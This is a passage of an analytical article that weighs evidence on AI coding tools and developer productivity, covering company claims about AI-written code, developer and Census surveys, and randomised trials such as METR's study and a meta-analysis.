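Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, announced on 22 April 2026 that AI generated about 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it. Pichai gave the figure in a blog post and in a video for Google's yearly cloud conference, a sales event. It had been 25% in October 2024 and 50% in the autumn of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Other companies have published figures that sound comparable:

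| Company | Announcement | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 75% of new code, April 2026 | Share of new code |
| Snap | 65% of new code, 2026 | Share of new code |
| Microsoft | About a third, 2025 | Share of code |
| Meta | Target for 2026: 65% of engineers use AI for more than 75% of their committed code | Share of engineers above a threshold |
| GitHub | More than 3 billion accepted Copilot suggestions | A total with no denominator |

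The figure for Microsoft comes from TechRadar's *Google Cloud Next 2026* (2026). Meta's figure is easy to misread. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) describes Meta as aiming for a level similar to Google's, but if 65% of the engineers wrote exactly 75% of their code with AI, the rest used none and everyone committed the same amount, the company's overall share would be 49%. GitHub's total number of accepted suggestions also looks smaller when divided among its users. GitHub's *Copilot*, a promotional post, also reports more than 20 million developers for the tool, or about 150 accepted suggestions each over the product's life.

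Particle News points out that Google hasn't said whether its share counts lines, accepted suggestions, commits or merged changes. The choice can greatly change the figure. Suppose the online shop merges ten changes in a week. Nine are fixes of 20 lines each, written almost entirely by hand, and the tenth is a set of tests with 1,820 lines that an agent wrote. AI wrote 91% of the lines but only 10% of the changes. If the developer also accepted one short completion in each of the nine fixes, the shop could truthfully report that AI contributed to 100% of its changes.

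The denominator can vary just as much. It may cover only what developers type or accept in the editor, as in Google's 2024 formula, or everything that reaches the main code, including files that non-AI programs generate. It also depends on the programming language. *From Translation to Superset* (Wang and Sengupta, 2026) describes using a model to translate a program of 648,000 lines of Rust into 41,000 lines of Python.

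Google's share under its 2024 formula was 50%, but Pichai's figure for new code that October was 25%. Different counting rules could easily explain the gap. If Google used the same definition throughout, the rise from 25% to 75% is better evidence than any single figure. The rise also fits with the spread of agents over the same period.

None of these shares can show how much time a company saved. Suppose a task takes a developer eight hours by hand, with two spent writing code and six spent understanding the problem, testing and talking to colleagues. If a model writes 75% of the code, it saves at most an hour and a half. If instructing the model and checking its work takes two hours, the task now takes eight and a half. A company with Google's share could save a great deal of time or lose some, and "approved by engineers" doesn't specify how long the approval took. The model may also write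 code that nobody would have written otherwise, such as a long set of tests. That raises the share and may well improve the software, but it doesn't save time.

Google made one claim about time, that agents and engineers together finished a complex migration six times faster than would have been possible a year earlier. Semafor considers such claims nearly impossible to fact-check. Migrations are the kind of task that suits agents best, so the sixfold gain is believable but a poor guide to the rest of Google's work.

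Averaging the shares from different companies wouldn't give a share for the industry either. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares Google's figure with two survey estimates and concludes that averaging them wouldn't work, because each covers different people and different code.

### When practitioners notice first

The best argument for using personal accounts is that they are available early. A careful study takes so long to run and publish that the tools have changed by the time it appears. *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened* makes this argument using examples from the winter of 2025–26. Karpathy reported going from writing 80% of his code by hand in November to having agents write 80% of it in December. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also dated a sudden improvement to December. Even in late February, the research group METR,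 which had run the most careful experiment on the older tools, could report only tentative signs that newer ones made developers faster. By then, some developers had refused to take part in its research if it meant working without AI.

Several experienced people independently noticed the same thing in the same month. This is strong evidence, and they were probably right that something had changed. But people are better at noticing how they work than how fast they work. Karpathy could hardly be wrong about whether an agent or a person was writing most of the code. It is much harder to tell whether projects took half as long, or the same time with less typing. Karpathy's report is more credible because he had expressed doubts publicly in October, and a sceptic who changes position has less to gain from the new one than a seller does. Brockman's report deserves less weight because OpenAI sells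 one of the agents in question.

An account deserves more weight when its author recorded the work as it happened, said what the result should be compared with, and left something that outsiders can inspect. Sumner's account does well on the first and third counts. The Bun repository is public, and *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* goes through its commits phase by phase. One late phase dealt with more than 14,000 remaining places where the code was marked "unsafe", meaning that the compiler can't fully check it for memory errors. Sumner later put the number at about 13,000, so readers can see how much of the promised safety had not yet been delivered. Willison (2026) tested another claim, that Claude Code already ran on the Rust version, by searching a copy of Claude Code on a personal computer. The copy contained a Bun version number higher than any the project had released, which fits Sumner's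 account.

Wang and Sengupta made a better comparison. They judged their translated program on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for coding agents, so others can run the same tasks. A long record in a public project can be even more useful, because it includes ordinary work as well as the showpiece. When Copilot's coding agent came out, Microsoft's .NET team began testing whether it could contribute anything meaningful to the repository for .NET's core code, a large and closely watched open-source project. The team published its findings in *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime*. Microsoft sells the agent, so it still has a commercial interest in the findings, but the pull requests are public, and outsiders can count the failures as well as the successes.

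## Surveys of use, trust and time saved

Researchers can survey thousands of people at unrelated firms, so the results don't depend on one shared codebase and set of habits, as they might in a study of twenty colleagues. But people choose whether to answer, and few have timed their own work. Developer surveys are therefore good evidence that most developers now use AI, and much weaker evidence of exactly how many do or how much time it saves them.

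### How many developers use AI

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) gathered 30,903 responses from 169 countries. The headline figure on use is that 80% of respondents used AI for at least an hour a day. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), the company's summary, adds several more percentages, which cover different groups of people:

| Figure | What it measures | Whom it covers |
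|---|---|---|
| 80% | AI use for at least an hour a day | "Respondents", but possibly only daily AI users |
| 73% | Daily use of coding assistants or agents | People who use such tools at all |
| 66% | Use of coding agents | AI users |
| 67% | Generating code in familiar areas | People who develop with AI |
| 62% | A favourable attitude to AI tools | The 14,428 people who answered that question |

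The 80% figure needs the most care because it may exclude people who don't use AI every day. A chart in the summary shows 26% of people using AI for one to two hours a day, 24% for two to four hours and 31% for longer, which adds up to 81%. But according to the text beside it, a third of daily users are in the top group. If the chart covers only daily users, the 80% describes how long they spend with the tools and can't show how many developers use them.

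Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026) puts the share of developers using AI tools at 44% in 2023 and 62% in 2024. The question about use changed in 2026, so a new figure wouldn't be directly comparable with these.

Far fewer people answered the questions on AI than took the survey, which had 103 questions in all. Of the 30,903, 21,115 gave the size of their employer, 18,876 rated their job satisfaction and 14,428, or 47%, gave their attitude to AI. With that many answers, chance alone would move the 62% by less than one percentage point either way. The people who didn't answer could move it much further. The 62% stands for 8,949 people, and 16,475 gave no answer. If all of those disliked AI, or all of them liked it, the favourable share of the whole group would be:

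lowest: 8,949 ÷ 30,903 ≈ 29%

highest: (8,949 + 16,475) ÷ 30,903 ≈ 82%

The true figure is unlikely to be near either extreme. The 62% may be somewhat too high, though, because people who are bored or annoyed by AI have good reason to skip questions about it.

DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) reports that 90% of nearly 5,000 technology professionals surveyed in June and July 2025 used AI at work. The executive summary also gives the share who "rely on AI" as 95%. This is a share of AI users, since the adoption chapter reports that 5% of users relied on it "not at all". The 95% therefore amounts to about 86% of all respondents. Users spent a median of two hours with AI on their last working day, and only 7% always turned to it when they had a problem to solve.

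There is no 2026 edition to compare this with. *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that DORA announced around the start of September it would not run its annual survey in 2026. In December 2025, DORA was still telling visitors to its website to wait for the 2026 survey (DORA, 2025). It has published other work since then, including a May 2026 report on the financial return from AI, which *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (DevOps Paradox, 2026) discusses.

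Circei, whose company sells measurements of engineering work, thinks the pause is defensible because a yearly survey is too slow. By the time teams stop citing a report, its data is about two years old. The 90% figure dates from before agents spread widely. DORA belongs to Google Cloud, and Google sells AI coding tools, so Circei is generous in calling DORA the last widely trusted source of comparisons that wasn't trying to sell a platform.

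### Who chooses to answer

Suppose 60% of developers use AI. Researchers invite 10,000 developers to a survey about it, and 3% of the users reply but only 1% of the others. They get 180 replies from users and 40 from non-users, and conclude that 82% of developers use AI. These numbers are invented, but the error follows a general formula:

measured share = (p × u) ÷ (p × u + (1 − p) × n)

Here p is the true share of users, u is the response rate among users and n is the response rate among everyone else. If u and n are equal, they cancel out and the measured share equals p. If they differ, inviting more people doesn't remove the bias. With 100,000 invitations, the researchers would still get 82%, but they would probably be more confident in that figure.

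Self-selection can also push a figure down. In Stack Overflow's 2026 results, 64% reported visiting the site less for simple questions. Developers who now take every question to an agent may have stopped visiting altogether, which would make them less likely to hear about the survey. Nobody knows whether the upward or the downward error is larger.

In the extreme case, a survey is open only to AI users, so n is zero and the formula gives 100% whatever the true share is. Such a survey can still show how users work. For example, 73% of those who use coding assistants or agents do so every day. The share of all developers who use the tools daily depends on how many use them at all. If 90% do, the share is 66%, but if only 60% do, it is 44%.

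### What firms tell the Census Bureau

Statistical offices avoid part of this problem because they draw their own samples from a register of businesses. The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to roughly 1.2 million firms, asking whether they used AI in the past two weeks and whether they expect to in the next six months. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of firms had used AI, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, 37% had.

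The survey's closest category to the software industry is the Information sector, which also includes film, broadcasting and telecoms. Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives the sector's adoption rate in early May 2026 as 39.7%, compared with 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail.

AI is used by 90% of DORA's respondents but only 40% of firms in the Information sector. Much of the gap arises because the Bureau counts all firms equally, whatever their size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a special set of AI questions from the Bureau's survey, reports that the 18% of firms using AI around the turn of the year employed 32% of workers. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used AI, or 60% to 70% when firms are weighted by number of staff.

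The remaining gap between the Census and DORA figures may arise partly because some firms in the Census survey employ few programmers, and whoever fills in the form may not know that a developer uses a coding agent. DORA's respondents also chose to take part in a survey about software delivery and AI. The two results are compatible, but one can't be used in place of the other, because the Census counts a firm as a user even if its sales team drafts emails with a chatbot and its programmers never use AI. Among the firms that had adopted AI, 57% used it in three business functions or fewer.

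Answers to the official survey can be checked against what firms later did, which is seldom possible with developer surveys. Around the turn of the year, firms' plans implied that adoption would reach 22% within six months. In July 2026 it stood at 21.7%, according to an analysis by the office company WeWork in Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *The AI Divide In Businesses*. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes a similar match in the first half of 2025, when about 9% of firms had planned to use AI. Two such matches would be unlikely if firms had answered carelessly.

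### How new answer options changed the figure for trust

Stack Overflow reports that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output in 2026, up from 31% the year before. In 2025 it had asked how far people trusted the accuracy of AI tools. In 2026 it asked about trust in the output of AI tools or agents and offered a new list of answers, most of which came with a condition. The 14,304 people who answered chose as follows:

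| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when the output is easy to verify | 48% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Don't trust it for most work tasks | 12% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |
| Not sure, or don't use AI tools | Under 1% |

The 87% is the sum of the four answers that begin with "trust". A developer who finds that the model gets one suggestion in five wrong, and so runs the tests every time, would probably have expressed distrust when asked about accuracy in 2025. In 2026 the obvious choice for the same developer, with the same opinion and habits, is "when the output is easy to verify", which Stack Overflow counts as trust.

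Other ways of grouping the same answers give very different trends. If we count only people who trust AI for many tasks, trust fell from 31% to 23%. If we count only those who also trust it for important decisions, trust is 7%. The most common answer, accepting output only after checking it, is hard to count as either trust or distrust because it describes a way of working more than a level of trust.

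Surveys from the same year can report very different levels of trust because their wording and respondents differ. In 2025, 30% of DORA's respondents had little or no trust in AI-generated code, which leaves about 70% with at least some. Stack Overflow's figure for trust that year was 31%.

Stack Overflow could have measured the effect of its new wording by asking a random half of respondents the old question. Any difference between the halves would come from the wording, and the rest of the change since 2025 would be closer to a real trend. Trust may well have risen, since the tools improved a great deal over that year, but the published figures can't show by how much.

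### Three times as fast, or twice as valuable

Questions about gains are harder to answer than questions about use, because people have to imagine their work without AI. METR put several such questions to 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The group included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

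Speed here means how much longer the tasks would have taken without AI. Value means what the work is worth to the person, their team or their managers. METR asked about value in three ways. Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's. They also estimated how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the work's value would remain without AI.

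The two measures come apart when AI changes which tasks people do. METR gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of a working week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If AI makes no difference to the other 90% of the week, the gain in speed is:

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

Without AI, though, the academic would never have spent 120 hours on a website. If the website is worth as much as eight hours of the academic's usual work, the week produced 44 hours' worth of value (36 + 8) instead of 40, or 1.1 times as much. Someone who reports working "nearly four times as fast" is therefore right about the tasks, but a manager who expects four times the output will be disappointed.

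Value is closer to what an employer wants to know, but it is also vaguer. METR designed the questions about months and about the remaining fraction to produce roughly matching answers, but the answers differed noticeably, so people evidently can't put a precise number on value.

There are also good reasons to think the answers are too high. METR recruited participants through GitHub, university directories, the social network X and its staff's contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and half of the final group regularly used Claude Code. METR paid about 70% of the participants an average of $200, which may have brought in some people with no strong views on AI. It still warns that people who start and finish such a survey may be unusual.

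METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of value of any group it studied. They knew of its earlier experiment, in which developers overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR leans slightly towards thinking that this knowledge made its employees' estimates more accurate, but they may instead have overcorrected, or do work that AI speeds up less. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

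Respondents put their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The 2025 figure agrees with what developers in the earlier experiment believed at the time. People's impressions are therefore consistent, but they may not be right, because the measured times in that experiment showed a slowdown. The rise from 1.3 to 2 could still be informative if people exaggerate by about the same factor each year, but nobody has tested whether they do.

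### Ten hours a week

Atlassian, which sells software for planning and tracking work, reported in *The State of Developer Experience in 2025* (2025) that 68% of developers said generative AI saved them more than ten hours a week. A year later the share had dropped to 26%, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Inside IT's *Zeitersparnis durch KI in der Softwareentwicklung sinkt* (2026), a Swiss report on the same survey, gives 25%.

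The first figure was surprising from the start. Atlassian had asked how many hours a week developers saved on tasks they would otherwise do manually, and published the answers in bands:

| Hours saved a week, 2025 | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Less than 4 | 1% |
| 4–10 | 31% |
| 11–20 | 46% |
| 21–30 | 19% |
| More than 30 | 3% |

Even if every respondent saved only the minimum in their band, the average saving would be about 11 hours, more than a quarter of a 40-hour week. Atlassian also cites a finding that developers spend only 16% of their time writing code, or about six and a half hours a week. Most of the saving would have had to come from other work, such as searching for information, testing and writing documentation. That is possible, since Atlassian asked about the whole week. But the *AI assisted engineering Q1 impact report* from DX, a measurement company that Atlassian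 now owns, puts the average saving from AI coding tools at 3.9 hours a week.

The published bands also do not include one for people who saved no time. Atlassian's *AI adoption is rising, but friction persists* says that 99% of developers reported time savings, a figure that counts everyone outside the lowest band. Respondents who have to choose from a list of hour ranges may assume that the middle range, here 11 to 20 hours, is normal.

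Atlassian presented the 68% as a jump from 2024, but that year it had asked how helpful AI tools were in improving productivity. In the 2024 survey, 30% answered "not at all" and 32% "slightly". Atlassian nevertheless wrote in its 2025 report that only 38% had reported "any time saving at all" in 2024. That number matches the share who answered "moderately", "very" or "extremely", so it leaves out everyone who had found the tools slightly helpful. The rise was partly due to Atlassian asking a different question.

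The fall to 26% may be due to differences between the surveys. In 2025 Atlassian surveyed 3,500 developers and managers in six countries. In 2026 it surveyed just over 1,100 developers and some 400 managers around the world, according to Inside IT. A different mix of countries, employers or job levels could move the figure by several points, and a different set of answer ranges could move it further. The two percentages measure a change in time saved only if both surveys asked similar groups of people the same question.

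Some of the fall could be real, because extra review can use up the time saved writing code. In 2026, 87% of the developers agreed that AI helped them write and ship code faster, but 65% reported extra work reviewing what it wrote. The evidence on friction, meaning whatever slows the work down, is less clear. Inside IT reports that 72% found more friction than before AI, while InfoQ reports that only 28% found noticeably less. The two figures add up to 100%, so the 72% may include people who had noticed no difference.

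The 68% was probably too high, since better tools are unlikely to have cut the number of people saving a lot of time by more than half in a year. People may also stop counting AI's help as time saved as they get used to it and no longer think of working without it as normal.

### Guessing the share of code

Surveys have also produced estimates of how much code AI writes. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed 1,149 people who wrote code or managed developers. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" 42% of the code they committed or contributed in 2025, EconoTimes reports. DX's figure for "AI-authored" code is 27.4%. The definitions could account for much of the difference, because a function that a developer wrote and then asked a model to tidy up is AI-assisted but hardly AI-authored.

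Sonar's 42% is also an average across developers, not a share of all their code. If one developer commits 10,000 lines, 80% of them from a model, and another commits 1,000 lines, 4% of them from a model, the average of their answers is 42%, but AI wrote 8,040 of the 11,000 lines, or 73%. A survey average will understate the overall share if heavy users of agents also produce the most code, and overstate it if people overestimate how much the model contributes. Google's 75% for its own new code therefore neither contradicts nor confirms Sonar's 42%.

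Few developers could recall how much of a year's code began as an accepted suggestion, especially after months of edits, and managers have to guess for a whole team. Their answers are best read as rough impressions of how involved AI is in the work.

### Faster delivery and more failures

In their 2025 survey, DORA's researchers asked people what AI had done for them. They also asked separately about AI use and software delivery, and checked whether the answers were correlated. People who used AI more reported higher throughput, meaning their changes reached users faster and more often. They also reported more delivery instability, with more releases that failed or needed unplanned repairs.

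In 2024, by contrast, DORA found that heavier AI use went with lower throughput as well as lower stability. It calls the reversal a key shift. But Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the researchers measured the outcomes differently in 2025, so some of the shift could come from the change in method. He also called the gain "not a huge improvement". DORA expresses its estimates in standard deviations, a measure of how much respondents differ from one another, and the scale on its chart ends at 0.2. An average team that improved by 0.2 would move from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

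Respondents estimated the delivery figures, as they did the hours saved. DORA asked them approximately what percentage of changes led to degraded service, and they chose from bands such as 4–8% and 8–16%. Developers who don't see incident reports would have to guess.

Even so, the finding on instability deserves more weight than most self-reports. Overly positive answers from people who like AI or their employer could create a false link between AI use and high throughput, but they would not easily create one between AI use and more failures.

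It is much less clear that AI causes the failures. DORA attributes them to teams writing code faster than their tests, reviews and release processes can safely handle. This is plausible, and it fits the many agent pull requests that show no sign of human review. But a start-up building a new product may adopt AI early, release several times a day and break things often, and it might have released and broken things just as often without AI. Failures could also lead to AI use, if teams with many outages turn to AI to write repairs quickly. Each unplanned repair is a deployment, so a team that keeps breaking its product can score higher on deployment frequency.

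Inexperience with the tools is a weaker explanation, because the median AI user in DORA's 2025 survey had been using AI for 16 months. DORA's 2026 report on returns, as related by DevOps Paradox, describes a dip in productivity over the first one to three months of use. Speed and failures also don't have to come together. Two of the seven types of team that DORA identified, which together made up about 40% of respondents, did well on both throughput and stability.

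Given this correlation, a manager whose team adopts AI can reasonably watch failed releases as closely as the number of changes. But it would be a mistake to use the correlation to forecast, for example, how many more failures to expect if the team doubles its AI use. For that, researchers have to follow the same teams before and after they adopt the tools, or randomly assign who may use them.

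## Controlled experiments on developer speed

Developers who use AI on only some tasks usually choose those tasks for a reason. At the online shop, someone might give the easy tickets to an agent and fix the payment code by hand. The agent's tickets would then take less time even if the agent made no difference. In a randomised trial, chance decides which tasks the developer may use AI on, so easy tickets, tired developers and slow reviewers are about equally common with and without AI. With enough tickets, a clear difference in average time is almost certainly due to the tool.

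Researchers can randomly assign the AI tool to developers or to tasks. If they assign it to developers, each person has the tool for the whole trial or not at all, and the trial needs many developers because some work much faster than others. If they assign it to tasks, each developer works both with and without the tool, so a much smaller group can be enough. In both designs, random assignment doesn't determine who joins the trial or which tasks they bring to it. This hardly mattered while developers were happy to work without AI, but it became a serious problem once many of them were not.

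### Trials of the first assistants

Peng and colleagues published the best-known early trial in 2023. They asked developers to write a basic HTTP server (a program that answers requests from web browsers) in JavaScript. Developers with GitHub Copilot took 55.8% less time than those without it, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026).

The task, writing a server, favoured the tool. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that most software work is nothing like it, and that a model's training data probably includes many similar servers. The developers could also see the tests their server had to pass. A 2024 trial by Paradis and colleagues, which also used a set task, found a smaller speedup of 21%.

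Cui and colleagues ran three workplace trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. If the tasks stayed the same size, each one took about 21% less time. According to Vilas Boas and colleagues' summary of the trials, junior developers made most of the gains, while senior developers who knew their codebase gained little or nothing. In a separate paper, Cui and colleagues report that weekly pull requests rose by 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture.

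These trials counted each pull request as a completed task, but developers decide how much goes into one. At the online shop, someone could submit the postcode fix and its tests as one pull request or two, and choosing two would double the count without adding any work. Becker and colleagues raise the same objection to trials that count commits or lines of code. Some of the 26% could come from smaller pull requests, though this objection doesn't show that the figure is wrong.

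### METR's trial with experienced developers

METR, the research group behind the 2026 survey of technical workers, tried to avoid both weaknesses by using real tasks and defining them before randomisation. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a research review, describes METR's trial as the first independent randomised trial in the literature it covers.

The 16 participants were regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions. Each developer listed real bugs, features and other work, and split anything that would take more than two hours. They then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR randomly marked each task "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed" only after the developer had made these forecasts.

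When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool, or none. Most used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025. When generative AI was not allowed, they could still use a search engine. They worked at their own pace, sent the result through the project's normal code review, and reported how long they had spent on the task before and after review. METR paid them $150 an hour and had them record their screens, partly to check that they followed the rules. It found three cases of cheating in 54 recordings.

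They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The measure was the percentage change in time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

A plain comparison of the averages gives a 34% increase. But by the developers' own forecasts, the coin had given the AI side slightly harder tasks. Random assignment balances the two sides only on average, and with 246 tasks some imbalance is normal. Becker and colleagues therefore used a regression that adjusts for the forecast difficulty, which in simplified form is:

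log(time) = a + b × AI + c × log(forecast time without AI) + noise

AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 otherwise. The logarithms turn differences into percentages, so one very long task doesn't outweigh twenty short ones. The estimate of b was about 0.174, and e^0.174 ≈ 1.19, so tasks took 19% longer with AI. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from 2% longer to 39% longer. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that these developers were slower with AI, but weak evidence of how much.

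The 19% slowdown is also the effect of allowing developers to use AI, whether or not they used it. Developers did not use AI in 16.4% of the AI-allowed tasks whose recordings METR labelled. If permission did not change how long those tasks took, the slowdown on tasks where developers did use AI was about 23% (19 ÷ 0.836).

### What the developers believed

METR also asked the developers, before and after, how much AI would change their working time. It put the same question to 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning, who received a detailed description of the trial and a payment that depended on their accuracy. The last column applies each answer to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI:

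| Who | Change in time with AI | Minutes for a 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts, forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% | 62 |
| Developers, forecast | −24% | 76 |
| Developers, afterwards | −20% | 80 |
| Measured | +19% | 119 |

After weeks of doing tasks with and without AI, the developers had changed their estimate of its effect on their speed by only four percentage points, and their new estimate was still 39 points from the measured effect.

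The developers could tell a long task from a short one. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without, and even the measured times came from their own reports. But they misjudged how work with AI compared with work without it. To make that comparison, they had to imagine the work done the other way, as people do when they answer surveys such as METR's.

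The screen recordings suggest one reason for the mistake. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the model, reviewing its output and, to a lesser extent, doing nothing visible on screen. Some also found work with AI less tiring. An hour of reading suggestions may feel shorter than an hour of typing, though METR didn't test this.

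Subtracting 39 points from every survey answer would be a mistake, because the gap comes from 16 people using the tools of early 2025 and may shrink as people learn what the tools are good at. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, attributes the gap partly to inexperience with AI. The trial gives this explanation only limited support. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed about as much as the others, and speed did not clearly improve over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The trial does show that experienced programmers can fail to notice when a tool is slowing them down.

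### Why they were slower

The slowdown is odd because nobody had to use AI. A developer who knew when the tool would help, and cared only about speed, could have ignored it on other tasks and lost no time. Some developers must have misjudged the tool or had other reasons to use it.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The first is this over-optimism. Second, the developers knew their projects so well that the model had little to add, and they lost more time on the tasks they knew best. Third, the projects were large and complex, which the developers said made the model perform worse. Fourth, the model's output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, most reported making major changes to clean up its code, and they spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning its output. Fifth, the model lacked knowledge that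 nobody had written down. At the online shop, a developer who has worked there for five years might know that the warehouse's label printer also reads the postcode field, but a model given only the payment code would lack that information.

The evidence was mixed or missing for nine other explanations. For example, some developers reported using AI more than usual because they were in an experiment, but those who reported normal use were slowed by a similar amount. Developers spent only 4% of their time waiting for the model. The trial was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups, and Becker and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative.

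Extra work could also explain the slowdown, since developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI. If those lines were useful tests or features, the trial would make AI look worse than it was. But the quality of the pull requests was similar with and without AI, and the developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed less than the rest. Kwa compares the ten developers who had both AI-allowed and AI-disallowed tasks, and estimates that they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per pull request when AI was allowed. A researcher who measured productivity by counting lines would therefore have reported a gain, even though the work took longer.

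### Whom the result covers

The trial covers developers making small changes to a large, old codebase they know very well. That describes work on many important projects, but not on a start-up's first product or in a developer's first week at a new job. Becker and colleagues say their results are consistent with large speedups in both settings. The early trials are also consistent with this, since senior developers gained little in Cui and colleagues' study and the developers in Peng and colleagues' study built something small from scratch.

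The tools date from February to June 2025. One participant, writing in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, was struck by how much more capable the models had become since taking part that February. The participant couldn't remember using agents at all at the start. The participant worked on the code of the discussion site LessWrong and felt that the term "open-source developer" suggested someone more eminent.

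How much can a single trial reveal about AI and developers in general? *modelling variation in the metr uplift study* answers this with a simple model of a trial's result:

result = average effect + peculiarities of this study + chance

Adding more tasks reduces the uncertainty due to chance, but not the uncertainty due to a study's peculiarities, such as its choice of projects, which stay the same however long the trial runs. Nobody can measure the size of that effect from only one study, so the post uses a range from collections of medical and economic trials.

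On the log scale, chance contributed an uncertainty of about 0.08 to METR's result. If similar studies typically differ from one another by 0.3, roughly the figure from the economic trials, the combined uncertainty is √(0.08² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.31. The average effect across all such studies could then range from about 35% less time to 119% more. Even if METR had collected an unlimited number of tasks, the range would still be 34% less to 114% more.

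By the post's calculations, the probability that AI slowed developers on average is between 66% and 79%, depending on the assumptions. Medical and economic trials may be a poor guide to software, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, headlines that reported METR's result as "AI makes developers slower" went well beyond what a trial of 16 people could show, and a second trial in a different setting would have been more informative than many more tasks in the same one.

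### Adding the studies together

Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, combined the studies that existed by 2025. They screened 10,115 records and found 14 studies that compared programming with and without AI, ten of them randomised. Nine measured the time to complete a task, four counted commits and one counted lines of code.

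To put these on one scale, they used Hedges' g:

g = (average with AI − average without AI) ÷ standard deviation × correction for small samples

The effect is therefore measured in standard deviations, as in DORA's survey. When the outcome is time taken, the sign is reversed so that a positive g always means higher productivity. The small-sample correction is tiny for all but the smallest studies, at about 2% with 40 participants.

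The pooled effect size (g) was 0.33, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.58. With AI, a typical programmer would move from the 50th percentile of those working without it to about the 63rd. Converting g into a percentage of time saved requires the mean and standard deviation of task times. If tasks take 120 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 60, a g of 0.33 means saving 20 minutes, or 17%. If the standard deviation is 30, it means saving 10 minutes, or 8%.

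The results depend heavily on where the study took place:

| Setting | Studies | g | A typical programmer moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 7 | 0.73 | 77th percentile |
| Enterprise | 3 | 0.19 | 58th percentile |
| Open source | 4 | 0.01 | 50th percentile |

Only the laboratory figure differs significantly from zero. But three enterprise studies and four open-source studies could easily miss a modest gain, so these results don't show that AI had no effect at work. The difference between the settings is also statistically significant. Maier and colleagues suggest that laboratory tasks are shorter, better defined and less dependent on knowledge of existing code, whereas real projects involve old code, colleagues and quality checks. This fits METR's explanations for its slowdown.

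The pooled effect of 0.33 is an average across settings where the effect varied widely. I², a statistic that estimates how much of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, was 99%. The estimated standard deviation of the true effects was about 0.47, larger than the average effect. If those effects follow a bell curve, AI would have lowered measured productivity in roughly a quarter of settings, so a manager who expects a gain of 0.33 could see a loss instead.

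Studies with a lower risk of bias also found smaller effects on average, with a g of 0.08 compared with 0.50 for the rest, although a difference of that size could be due to chance. The pooled estimate stayed between 0.24 and 0.38 when any one study was left out, so the positive average doesn't depend on a single result.

I am not convinced by Maier and colleagues' inference that better models may not be a main driver of productivity. They added the studies one at a time in order of publication and found that the pooled effect settled at about 0.33, although the models were improving quickly. But a running average is slow to change. If 15 studies averaged 0.3 and a sixteenth, of a much better tool, found 1.5, the average would rise only to about 0.38. GitHub Copilot was also the main tool in six of the 14 studies, and the search ended with work published in 2025. The meta-analysis is good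 evidence about the assistants of 2022 to early 2025, but it provides almost no evidence about the agents that came after.

### The second trial

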